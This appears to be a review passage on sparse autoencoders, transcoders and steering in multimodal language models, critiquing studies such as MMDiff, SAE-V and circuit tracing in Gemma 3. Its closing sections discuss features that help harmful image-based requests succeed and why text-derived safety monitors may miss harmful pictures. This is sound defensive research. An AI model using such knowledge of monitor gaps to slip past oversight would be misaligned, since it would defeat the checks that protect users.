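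*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests how the mix of image and text tokens affects training. Three autoencoders started from a dictionary for the original language model and continued training on a multimodal model. One was trained on all 31.6 million tokens, another on only the 28.4 million image tokens, and the third on only the 3.2 million text tokens. The text-only version quickly reached a low error, while the other two improved more slowly and ended with higher errors. An autoencoder trained on all the tokens from random starting values did worst. The starting dictionary had already learned to describe text, so these results don't show that a text-only dictionary is better for images.

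*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) trains similar versions of the dictionary on 50,000 pictures with questions and examines how far their directions move from the original. The directions moved least with text-only training. Including image tokens made the most difference in early layers, where the directions moved more because the projector's output is still unlike the language model's own activations.

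### Features explained by a larger model

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, trained an autoencoder at layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a successor to LLaVA built on Llama 3. They trained it on the model's fine-tuning data, about 779,000 examples. The dictionary had 131,072 features, with 256 active per token. Doubling the dictionary's size did not lower the loss.

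To name a feature, they took the five images, out of 46,684, with the highest average activation and blacked out every patch where the feature was inactive. A larger model, LLaVA-OV-72B, then described what the visible parts had in common. To check a description, they had a segmentation model outline everything in the image that fitted it, then divided the overlap between that region and the active patches by the total area the two covered. This score averaged 0.20 over 5,000 features, compared with 0.005 for random images. The typical match is therefore well above chance but still loose, since a score of 0.20 for two regions of equal size means that only a third of each lies inside the other. Descriptions of materials scored 0.39 and those of colours 0.10.

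GPT-4o judged 89% of a sample of descriptions consistent with the highlighted regions, while people accepted 75% of a smaller sample. Automatic judges may therefore accept somewhat too many descriptions, which matters because later studies depend on automatic judging.

Zhang and colleagues also steered the model by setting single features to a high value on every token. Raising a feature for people eating while the model generated a story about Alice and Bob made Bob greedy in the story. The feature was also active on the word "hungry" written in a picture, but the model received that word as image tokens, not text, as with the word "spider" in Goh and colleagues' pictures. In another example, the model's answer said that a map showed Bolivia covering part of the Amazon Basin, although Bolivia was not on the map. Raising a feature for the word "Barcelona" on street signs removed the false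 answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this feature directs the model towards text in the image, but it is odd that a feature for a Spanish city would do this, and they chose it after looking for features that worked.

In a broader test, the model was shown a white image and asked what it saw. Of 100 features for objects, only 11 changed the answer when steered. Most of the descriptions therefore cover what activates a feature, without evidence that the feature affects what the model writes.

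### How overlap changes with depth

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent the same thing in images and text at different depths. They trained autoencoders at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which is built on the language model Vicuna. Training used 1.5 billion tokens from 1.2 million captioned images, with the numbers of image and text tokens balanced. Each dictionary had about 32,000 features, of which an average of five were active per token.

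When Rajaram and colleagues replaced the image tokens with reconstructions, the model's scores on three tests of questions about images fell only slightly. Replacing the text tokens as well reduced accuracy to near chance. They attribute this to the difference between captions, which dominated the training data, and multiple-choice questions. These dictionaries may therefore be less reliable for text than for images.

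Expert raters examined 25 features from each layer, using images and texts from across each feature's activation range. They described the images and texts separately, then judged whether the descriptions matched. The proportions of matching features and matching neurons both rose with depth. Rajaram and colleagues conclude that the two modalities have quite separate representations that become increasingly shared with depth. Because each layer's sample is small, the general trend is more trustworthy than the value at any one layer. If ten of the 25 features matched, for example, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

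The sharing also seems to increase after the layers where the image tokens most affect the output. Setting all image tokens to zero in an early layer ruined the model's descriptions, but doing so after layer 12 had a negligible effect on their coherence. Coherence is an imperfect measure, because a fluent description can be wrong about the picture, but steering gave similar results. For pairs of ImageNet classes, Rajaram and colleagues subtracted the average image-token activation of one class from that of the other and added the difference to every image token. This changed what the model described, and worked better in earlier layers. When steered towards "pizza", the model described a picture of hay bales on a farm as a picnic. Combinations of as few as 20 dictionary features had nearly the same effect as the full steering vectors, so the dictionaries contain directions that affect the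 model's descriptions.

They then repeated the experiment with directions taken from text. One version used the vectors the model uses to predict the class names as output words, and the other used the model's activations while processing those names. Neither steered the image tokens better than random vectors did. This suggests that a direction taken from the word "dog" does not work on pictures of dogs at the depths where image tokens affect the answer most.

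The fading role of image tokens may help explain Zhang and colleagues' low success rate, since layer 25 is late in the network. But it can't be the whole explanation, because they steered text tokens as well as image tokens.

### Two descriptions for one feature

In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) sorted the first 5,000 features of Zhang and colleagues' dictionary by modality. They ran pictures paired with questions and answers through LLaVA-NeXT and averaged each feature's activation separately over image tokens and text tokens. For each feature, they kept the five examples with the highest image average and the five with the highest text average.

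Lanza and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter LLaVA model to identify one concept in each feature's image examples and one in its text examples, or to report that there was none. They also gave the model the question and answer for each masked image, and the full image for each text. If a feature had two concepts, they compared them using the text encoders of CLIP and ALIGN, another joint embedding model. They called the feature multimodal if the cosine similarity was above 0.8 with both encoders. Otherwise they assigned it to the modality whose concept fitted its examples better.

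The result was 2,291 textual features, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones, including kayaking and breakfast food. "Black and white photography" counted as textual, although a photograph can be black and white. The multimodal count depends heavily on the cutoff, rising to 223 at 0.7 and falling to 23 at 0.9. It would help to know how many randomly paired concepts pass each cutoff, because short phrases can have similar embeddings without meaning the same thing.

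The labels also depend on the examples used. Among the first 1,000 features, Lanza and colleagues found 19 multimodal ones with the LLaVA-NeXT data and 9 with questions about COCO pictures. The number of visual features also differs between procedures. Zhang and colleagues' procedure had found 1,391 visual concepts among the same 5,000 features, about three times as many as Lanza and colleagues found.

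The new visual descriptions fit their images better. When ranked by CLIP against all the other descriptions, they came first for their own images 45% of the time, compared with 15% for Zhang and colleagues' descriptions. Some of that gain may come from having fewer competing descriptions, and some from the extra text, since an answer that names the object makes it much easier to identify.

### Making a feature cover an object

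The autoencoders described so far process each patch separately, so nothing encourages a feature to cover a whole object. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) gives two examples from layer 5 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A feature for a hat was also active on the wearer's black suit, and a feature for glasses on a table was not active on a glass further away.

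Their structured autoencoder first divides each picture into 20 regions. Patches tend to join the same region if they attend strongly to each other, averaged over the model's layers, and lie close together. Two penalties then apply to the features' activations on these regions. If $s_j^g$ is the length of the list of feature $j$'s activations over the patches of region $g$, the penalties are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exclusive}} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_j \Big(\sum_g s_j^g\Big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g \sum_j s_j^g ,$$

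with $c$ features and $G$ regions. For the penalties, every active feature counts as 1, so they affect where features are active without shrinking their strengths.

Suppose a feature is active on four patches. If all four are in one region, $s$ is $\sqrt{4} = 2$ and the feature adds 4 to the sum in the exclusive penalty. If they are split equally between two regions, it adds $(\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{2})^2 = 8$. The exclusive penalty is therefore lower when a feature stays within one region. The group penalty is lower when the same feature is active throughout a region. One feature active on all four patches of a region adds 2 to the sum in the group penalty, while four different features, each active on one patch, add a total of 4.

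Liao and colleagues trained plain and structured autoencoders at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20, with 114,688 features. The plain version had 256 features active per token and the structured one had between 180 and 215, and both explained over 99% of the variance. At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and its best-fitting region was 0.516 for the plain version and 0.594 for the structured one. However, the regions in this test come from the same grouping method as those in the training penalties, so the structured autoencoder's training favoured a high score. Regions outlined by people would provide a more independent test.

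In a separate comparison, adding only the exclusive penalty to the plain autoencoder raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.568, meaning that features kept to one region more often. But patches within a region shared far fewer features, and the score for this sharing fell from 0.199 to 0.080. Adding the group penalty as well raised that score only to 0.153, so patches of the same object still had less in common than with the plain autoencoder.

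Liao and colleagues also tested whether the images that activate a feature agree with its text examples. One model described each active image region, and a second model summarised the image descriptions and the text examples separately. The second model then compared the two summaries, and any score above zero counted as a match. The table gives the share of features with summaries in both modalities, then the share of those whose summaries match. Multiplying the two gives the share of all summarised features that match across modalities.

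| Layer | Plain: both, % | Plain: of these, matching, % | Plain: matching overall, % | Structured: both, % | Structured: of these, matching, % | Structured: matching overall, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2 | 29.4 | 22.7 | 72.1 | 33.7 | 24.3 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 32.7 | 25.2 | 48.2 | 36.6 | 17.6 |
| 15 | 68.1 | 32.2 | 21.9 | 40.4 | 34.8 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 65.6 | 30.8 | 20.2 | 54.9 | 31.9 | 17.5 |

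The method raised the match rate among features active on both modalities, which Liao and colleagues emphasise, but it left fewer such features. The overall share of features with matching meanings fell at three of the four layers. The penalties apply only to image patches and turned many features into image-only ones, whose share at layer 15 rose from 27% to 58%. The method may make the remaining multimodal features cleaner, but it does not make images and text share more of the dictionary.

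Four dog features in the structured dictionary are active on both images and text, but only two represent a shared concept. One of these is active on dogs in many settings and on words such as "puppy", and the other on dogs with their tongues out and on text that mentions this. A third feature is active on pictures of pugs, but its text summary is the word "umpire". The fourth is active on descriptions of Pomeranians, but its image summary is an urban skyline.

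### Concepts built from other concepts

A flat dictionary has another weakness, which is that it doesn't record that trucks and jeeps are both vehicles. Nested dictionaries address this by reserving their early features for general concepts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, object that every longer version of a nested dictionary reuses those early features, so one bad early feature affects all the levels after it. Their alternative trains a second autoencoder on the *directions* of the first. If the first dictionary has $n$ directions $d_j$, the second minimises

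$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\lVert d_j - \hat d_j \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert u_j \rVert_1\Big),$$

where $u_j$ is the second autoencoder's sparse code for $d_j$, $\hat d_j$ is its reconstruction and $\lVert u_j \rVert_1$ adds up the code's absolute values. Each first-level feature belongs to whichever second-level feature is most active on its direction. The two autoencoders train together, so the grouping also influences which first-level directions emerge.

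Zhao and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA-1.5-13B. They took LLaVA's activations from layer 39 of the language model, near its end, and the other two models' activations from the image encoder. To score a group, they averaged the embeddings of the images that activate each of its features and measured how similar these averages were within the group. For LLaVA on COCO, the mean score was 0.94, compared with 0.81 for a nested dictionary.

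The flat baselines had no groups of their own, so Zhao and colleagues also grouped every dictionary's features with the same clustering method. On ImageNet with Qwen3-VL, SAE++ then scored 0.70 and the next best method scored 0.57, a smaller lead than with each method's own groups.

Very high scores are a reason for caution. With SAE++'s own groups, the median for Qwen3-VL was 1.00 on both ImageNet and COCO, so the features' average images were nearly identical in at least half the groups. Related but distinct concepts, such as trucks and jeeps, should differ more than that. More likely, some groups contain near-duplicates of one concept, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge their score does not penalise. The typical ImageNet group had only four features.

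Steering Qwen3-VL by adding a whole group of features made the intended concept appear in 71% of descriptions, compared with 60% for the group's best single feature, 41% for a matching group from a nested dictionary and 11% without steering. Removing the group succeeded in 40% of cases, compared with 34% for removing the single feature. Steering several features probably changes the activations more than steering one, so a comparison at equal strength would be fairer.

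SAE++ has not yet been used to study how images and text relate. In principle, its second level could group an image feature for dogs with a text feature for dogs without forcing them onto one direction. That would work only if the two directions were closer to each other than to the directions for other animals.

### Why the counts disagree

The share of features that represent the same thing in both modalities differs widely between the three studies that looked for it.

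| | Liao and colleagues, plain version | Lanza and colleagues | Rajaram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and layers | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layers 5–20 | LLaVA-NeXT-8B, layer 25 | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, layers 8–24 |
| Training data | Pictures with one-sentence captions | The model's fine-tuning data | Long captions, equal numbers of image and text tokens |
| Active features per token | 256 | 256 | About 5 |
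| Features with any description | 97–99% | 58% | – |
| Of these, described in both modalities | 66–77% | About 9% | – |
| Of these, descriptions agree | 20–25% | 5% (1–8% at other cutoffs) | Rises with depth |

The last two rows are percentages of all described features. The 9% is based on the assumption that the 249 features in Lanza and colleagues' comparison of cutoffs are those with two proposed concepts.

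Thresholds explain much of the difference between the reported shares. In Lanza and colleagues' data, raising the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces the share nearly tenfold. In Qwen2.5-VL, requiring the two descriptions to agree reduces it by about two thirds. But even the most lenient cutoff for LLaVA-NeXT gives 8%, well below the 20–25% for Qwen2.5-VL.

Most of the remaining difference arises earlier, when a model decides whether a feature has a describable concept. Liao and colleagues found a description for 98.8% of features at layer 5 with their two-step procedure, compared with 66.4% when they gave a model the examples directly, as Lanza and colleagues did. A procedure that almost always finds a theme will also find one in a few stray activations on the other modality. Shuffling the examples between features would show how often this happens.

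The layer is a weaker explanation because the trends conflict. Rajaram and colleagues found more sharing in later layers, while sharing in Qwen2.5-VL was slightly lower at layer 20 than at layer 5. Qwen and LLaVA may differ in this respect, but the studies also used very different sparsity levels and criteria for a match.

The training mix explains even less. Image tokens probably dominated the data for both Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT-8B, but image-only features outnumbered text-only ones by about four to one in Qwen2.5-VL, while text-only features led by five to one in LLaVA-NeXT-8B. The effect of the mix on sharing will stay uncertain until someone varies the mix while holding the model, layer and labelling method fixed.

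### The contrast with joint embedding models

Dictionaries trained inside multimodal language models look much less split between images and text than the standard ones that Papadimitriou and colleagues and *From Flat to Hierarchical* describe for CLIP and other joint models. In Qwen2.5-VL, at least two thirds of the features have descriptions in both modalities.

Much of this contrast may come from how shared features were counted. Using a loose count, Kaushik and colleagues found that 65% of the features in a standard CLIP dictionary were shared, about the same as in Qwen2.5-VL. A proper comparison would apply the energy-weighted modality score to a multimodal language model's dictionary.

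One difference does come from the models. CLIP's text encoder never receives the picture, whereas LLaVA places the question and answer after the image tokens, and attention lets each word take in information from them. So a dog feature may be active on the word "it" in an answer because the picture shows a dog. This is a form of sharing, but it doesn't show that the word "dog" would activate the feature in text without a picture.

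In a preliminary test on LLaVA-1.5, Olson and colleagues compared the top 1% of features in images with the top 1% in text for each ImageNet class they examined. The two sets overlapped for most classes. Two random sets of that size would share about 1% of their features, so the size of the overlap is more informative than the fact that the sets overlap.

The steering results suggest that LLaVA's earlier layers may resemble CLIP more than the counts imply. Lee and colleagues argue that CLIP uses different directions for images and text. If LLaVA also does this before its image tokens lose their influence, directions taken from words should fail to steer images, and Rajaram and colleagues found that they did. Kravets and colleagues' edits with text directions also mostly failed when they had not trained the projector to fit the text dictionary.

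## Tracing and changing a model's behaviour through multimodal features

Zhang and colleagues steered features in LLaVA-NeXT and found that a feature can represent a recognisable object yet have no effect on what the model writes. Steering a feature can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the feature's meaning, because a large enough change in any direction disturbs the output. Researchers therefore also need to steer with a random direction, or one from a simpler method, on the same questions for comparison.

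### From a picture of Mars to the word "Mars"

An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one layer, but not how they produce the features of the next. Much of that computation happens in feed-forward blocks, small networks that transform each token's vector separately. A transcoder is a sparse layer that imitates such a block. It has an encoder and a decoder like an autoencoder, but it predicts the block's output from the block's input $x$:

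$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained one transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, a multimodal language model from Google. For a given picture and prompt, they then built a graph of which features drive which. The contribution of an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \,\big(d_s^{\top} J\, e_t\big),$$

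where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ the direction it adds, $e_t$ the encoder row that detects $t$, and $J$ a matrix that describes how the layers in between pass on a small change. If a feature for planets has an activation of 3 and the bracket is 0.4, it adds 1.2 to the input of a feature for Mars. People then group features with similar roles by hand, and the simplified graph is called a circuit.

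One circuit explains how the model completes "This is the planet" when the picture shows Mars. Gemma's image encoder cuts the picture into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 image tokens, each covering about 16 patches. The circuit starts from these tokens, which activate visual features, including a general one for planets. More specific features follow and converge on a single feature that represents both the look of Mars and the word "Mars". That feature contributes most to the output "Mars". The planet features also activate features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contains neither.

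To check the circuit, Yang and colleagues switched off the middle-layer visual features for Mars and switched on those found for a picture of Earth. The later features and the output all changed to Earth. A random change of the same size might have stopped the model from writing "Mars", but it would have been very unlikely to produce "Earth". A simpler direction might have worked as well, such as the difference between the average activations on pictures of the two planets. Rajaram and colleagues changed LLaVA's descriptions using a direction of that kind, but Yang and colleagues do not report comparing their features with one. They also ran their interventions in a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of the original blocks, and judged the results by inspection.

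The Earth features came from a picture, so the experiment doesn't show whether the word "Earth" would have produced the same ones. Yang and colleagues found features that combine appearance and meaning only from about layer 20 onwards, which suggests that the word would have produced different features in the middle layers.

### What the graph leaves out

The graph keeps attention fixed at the pattern it had for one picture and prompt. It can show that information moved from an image token to the last word of the prompt, but not why the model attended to that token. If a feature affects the output only by directing attention towards the planet, the graph does not show that effect.

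The transcoders also copy the blocks imperfectly. The graph puts the difference between a block's true output and the transcoder's output in an error node, which has no name. If the planet feature adds 1.2 to the input of the Mars feature and error nodes add another 1.2, half of that input is unexplained. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained their own transcoders on the same version of Gemma. These left about 5% of the variance unexplained in an average layer, which is small for one layer, but errors can add up across 34 layers.

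These gaps make it harder to interpret a missing feature. When Yang and colleagues showed Gemma a hand with six fingers, it counted five. In the graph, a visual feature for hands fed directly into features for the number five, and they found no feature for six. They suggest that the image encoder did not represent the extra finger strongly enough. The information could also have been in an error node, or in a feature that they didn't recognise. Suppressing the hand feature and asking again would at least show whether that feature caused the answer "five".

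Damianos and colleagues compared their transcoders with autoencoders trained on the output of the same blocks. They used each method to find the ten image patches most important to a word in a caption, then blanked out those patches. Blanking out the transcoder's patches tended to lower the word's probability more. Their evidence comes from individual captions, and they did not include a baseline of ten random patches.

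A control used questions unrelated to the picture, such as "What is the capital of France?" Blanking the selected patches then had almost no effect. This is weak evidence that the method selects the right patches, because blanking *any* patches should have no effect on such a question. The graph also showed few connections from the image to the answer, which is more informative.

Few of the features were specific. Only four of 40,960 were active on a single word, and about half were active on 21 to 100 words. Counting words is a strict test of specificity, because a good dog feature should also be active on "puppy" and "poodle". However, 45 features were active on all 2,413 words in the test, so they can't represent any one concept.

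Damianos and colleagues also used the shape of the graphs to predict whether an answer was a hallucination. Given one hallucinated and one correct answer, their classifier would rank the hallucinated one as more suspicious 68% of the time, compared with 55% for their random baseline. They tested the classifier on only 150 answers and did not compare it with simpler signals such as the model's own confidence.

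### Features that multimodal training changed

Circuit tracing explains one answer at a time. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* introduces MMDiff, a method for searching a whole dictionary for features that affect a type of task. It starts from what changed when a language model learned to process images. MMDiff takes a dictionary for the original language model, continues training it on the multimodal model, and compares each feature's direction before and after.

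The comparison makes sense only if feature 500 is still the same feature afterwards. Training on text tokens worked best because it moved the directions least. A text token that comes after the picture receives visual information through attention, but its activation still resembles those of the original language model.

MMDiff selects features in three steps. First, it keeps features that are active when the input includes an image and whose directions are among the 25% that turned most. Of these, it keeps the ones that are clearly more active on one type of question, such as spatial questions, than on ordinary questions. For example, a feature active on 12% of tokens in spatial questions and 3% in ordinary ones passes, because its odds of being active are 4.4 times as high in spatial questions and the minimum is 3. Finally, it replaces the question with a neutral one, such as "Describe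 how the items are arranged", and discards features that are no longer active, since they may have responded only to words like "left".

The measure of change is somewhat noisy. For PaliGemma 2, a multimodal model built on Gemma 2, a feature whose old and new directions had a cosine of 0.88 could count as changed. When the researchers repeated the training with another seed, about 16% of features had a cosine below 0.9 between the two runs. Some features that seem to have changed may therefore differ only by chance, although the ten the study reports for spatial relations were very stable, with an average cosine of 0.98.

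### Removing the changed features

To remove a feature with direction $v$ of length 1, the researchers subtract it from every activation vector $y$:

$$y \leftarrow y - (y \cdot v)\,v .$$

The intervention removes features in every layer, but only at text tokens. Removing the top spatial features lowered accuracy on questions about spatial relations by an average of 10.1 points in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 in InternVL3.5-2B. Accuracy on general questions about images changed by at most 1.5 points. Removing five features for reading text in images had a similarly specific effect, lowering accuracy on the matching kind of text by an average of 16.9 points.

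For PaliGemma 2, the researchers also tested simpler ways of choosing spatial features.

| How they chose the features | Change on spatial questions, points | Change on general questions, points |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| The same, and still active with neutral questions | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| More active on spatial questions, and changed by training | −1.0 | −0.2 |
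| All three criteria | −12.3 | −0.1 |

A random direction does clearly worse. Features chosen only because they are more active on spatial questions also lower accuracy on those questions, but they harm performance on everything else even more. The comparison with the original language model seems to filter out features that the whole model depends on.

The size of the effect is less certain. About 60% of spatial candidates pass the test with neutral questions. If those features lower accuracy by 12.3 points on average and the rest do nothing, the average drop across all spatial candidates before that test should be about 7 points, not 1. The researchers rank their top features by the drop they cause, and they measure each feature's effect on questions drawn from the examples that activate it most. The 12.3-point average therefore probably describes the most effective features under favourable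 conditions. A fairer random baseline would test many random directions and report the ten with the largest drops.

The same procedure found no useful features in an autoencoder trained from scratch on LLaVA-MORE. Removing its ten top-ranked features changed spatial accuracy by only 0.2 points on average. All ten were active on every spatial example, so the ranking could not distinguish spatial features from features that are always active, and better candidates may have ranked lower.

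The steering relies mostly on a simpler direction, the average activation on correct spatial descriptions minus the average on incorrect ones. The researchers added this direction to activations in the version of PaliGemma 2 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

| What they added | Gain on spatial questions, points |
|---|---|
| One feature's direction | 2.6 |
| The directions of all ten features | 3.7 |
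| Difference in averages, one layer | 9.0 |
| Difference in averages, several layers | 10.8 |
| The same, plus one feature's direction | 12.6 |

The method gains 10.8 points without a dictionary, and the feature adds another 1.8. The dictionary is more useful for finding something specific to remove than for improving the model.

### Side effects on safety

The researchers also looked for features that help harmful requests succeed. They used VLSBench, a set of requests whose harmful meaning is clear only from the picture, and had another model judge whether PaliGemma 2 complied with each one. Removing the top feature in each of six categories, such as self-harm or privacy, lowered the success rate of these requests by 18 to 28 points. The average drop over all 1,061 candidate features was 9.7 points, which better reflects the effect of a typical candidate. Accuracy on ordinary yes-or-no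 questions hardly changed.

A lower success rate doesn't always mean the model refused. Removing some features made it produce broken text, which also doesn't help an attacker, and the researchers had to filter those features out afterwards. As a control, they used harmless requests to check whether the edited model starts to give unsafe answers, but not whether it refuses more often. The random-direction test covered only spatial questions, so it isn't clear how much of the 9.7 points would come from removing a random direction.

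### Choosing training examples by agreement

Features can also change a model indirectly, by helping to choose its training data. Lou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-V*, trained autoencoders on multimodal data and asked how well each feature's images and text agree. For feature $k$, they take the five text tokens $t_i$ and the five image tokens $v_i$ that activate it most and average the cosines of their activation vectors:

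$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \cos(t_i, v_i) .$$

The score of a training example is the sum of $\omega_k$ over all features active on it, so it depends on the number of active features as well as their agreement. An example with three active features weighted 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 scores 1.2, while one with ten features each weighted 0.2 scores 2.0. A simple count of active features is therefore the right comparison. Lou and colleagues include two such counts, one of all active features and one of those active on both image and text tokens in the same example.

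The researchers filtered 40,000 examples in which people or models had compared answers to questions about pictures, retrained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on the best ones, and tested it on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about images. Selecting 20% of the data by the agreement score gave a result of 104.2, or 108% of the result with all the data. Selecting half the data by the simpler count of features active on both images and text gave the best result, 108.2, or 115%. Both methods did better than random selection at these proportions, and even the plain count of active features usually did.

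The advantage also appeared in Chameleon-7B, a model that converts pictures into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. With another dataset, training on the best 10% of examples gave 125% of the score from training on all of them. However, these are the best results from several filters and proportions, chosen by their test scores, so the gains look larger than one could expect in practice. IFD, an existing text-data filter that Lou and colleagues adapted to images, performed about as well, and its best score was slightly higher, but it requires training an extra model.

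These experiments show that counts of active features help pick useful examples, but not that agreement between images and text is the reason, or that the model uses the features. Lou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 between a model's average agreement score and its test result, but other effects of the filtering could raise both.

### Adding text directions to image tokens

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took directions from text and applied them to pictures, which none of the experiments above did. They took directions for ideas such as counting and spatial relations from three language models that had never processed images, then added them to multimodal models built on the same language models. They found the directions in three ways: averaging relevant autoencoder features,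 taking a difference in average activations, and training a probe.

In their first example, they added a text feature for "red" to the image tokens of a plain yellow-orange image at layer 20 of PaliGemma 2, then asked the model for the colour. As they increased the feature's strength, the most probable answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. A random direction would be unlikely to produce that sequence, so the text feature seems to keep roughly its usual meaning when added to image tokens.

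The broader test used questions about spatial relations and counting. The table shows the gains in accuracy, averaged over the three models, separately for directions added to text tokens and to image tokens.

| Gain, points | Relations, text tokens | Relations, image tokens | Counting, text tokens | Counting, image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Difference in averages | 6.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
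| Probe | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The gains on image tokens are small. Each model answered 150 questions per task, so an average gain of 2.5 points means 11 more right answers out of 450. For relations, the simpler difference in averages did much better than autoencoder features on text tokens, but not on image tokens. Gan and colleagues also tested five other datasets, choosing the type of token separately for each. The difference in averages again had the largest average gain, 7.6 points compared with 6.0 for autoencoder features.

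Gan and colleagues compare their directions with better prompts, which helped little, but not with random vectors. They searched over 16 layers and six strengths for each direction, and a random vector given the same search might also improve answers by making the model less biased towards one answer. They used separate questions for the search, which guards against lucky results but does not rule out this explanation. A direction for attributes such as colour also improved answers about spatial relations in one model, so the effect does not depend entirely on the direction's meaning.

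*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes the missing comparison with random directions, but for transfer between sets of pictures. A probe direction for left and right, learned from one set, corrected 46.9% of Qwen2-VL-2B's mistakes on another, compared with 6.2% for random directions. Making the same comparison for directions learned from text would show how much of Gan and colleagues' gain comes from transfer.

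Gan and colleagues' results are more favourable than those of Rajaram and colleagues and of Kravets and colleagues, whose text directions mostly failed to steer the image tokens of ordinary models. The difference may come partly from the models, since image tokens in PaliGemma 2 can attend to the question and so may already contain some text information. But Idefics3, the third model that Gan and colleagues tested, processes tokens in order like LLaVA, and autoencoder features applied to its image tokens still gained 4.7 points on relations. The task may matter more, because turning one object into another probably requires a more precise direction than making a model attend to positions.

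### Monitoring images with features learned from text

A text feature for dangerous requests could also flag dangerous pictures if it is active on the right images, whether or not it can steer the model. Templeton and colleagues' examples from Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that text features can be active on the right images, but results from other models give reasons to doubt this.

In Llama 3.2 11B Vision, certain middle layers process harmful and harmless text differently. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) reports no significant difference in those layers between harmless requests and requests with harmful pictures. The test compares whole activations, so a single feature might still distinguish the two kinds of request. But a detector that relies on the overall difference found in text would miss the harmful pictures.

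The MMDiff features have a related problem. When the researchers replaced the picture in each request with a blank one and left the text unchanged, the safety features kept an average of 78% of their activation and the spatial features 92%. The harmful meaning of these requests is supposed to depend on the picture, yet most of the activation remains without it. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* correctly treats the drop as evidence that the features depend on images, but an alarm based on how strongly they activate could easily confuse a harmful picture with a harmless one.

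Safety training can also fail to transfer. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) found in *Modal Aphasia* that a model with safety training only on text could still generate unsafe images. This result concerns images a model generates, so it doesn't directly test an alarm for images a model receives. One could test such an alarm by setting its threshold using text alone, then measuring how many harmful images it catches and how often it reacts to harmless ones. Comparing it with a probe trained on labelled images would show how much the text-based alarm misses.
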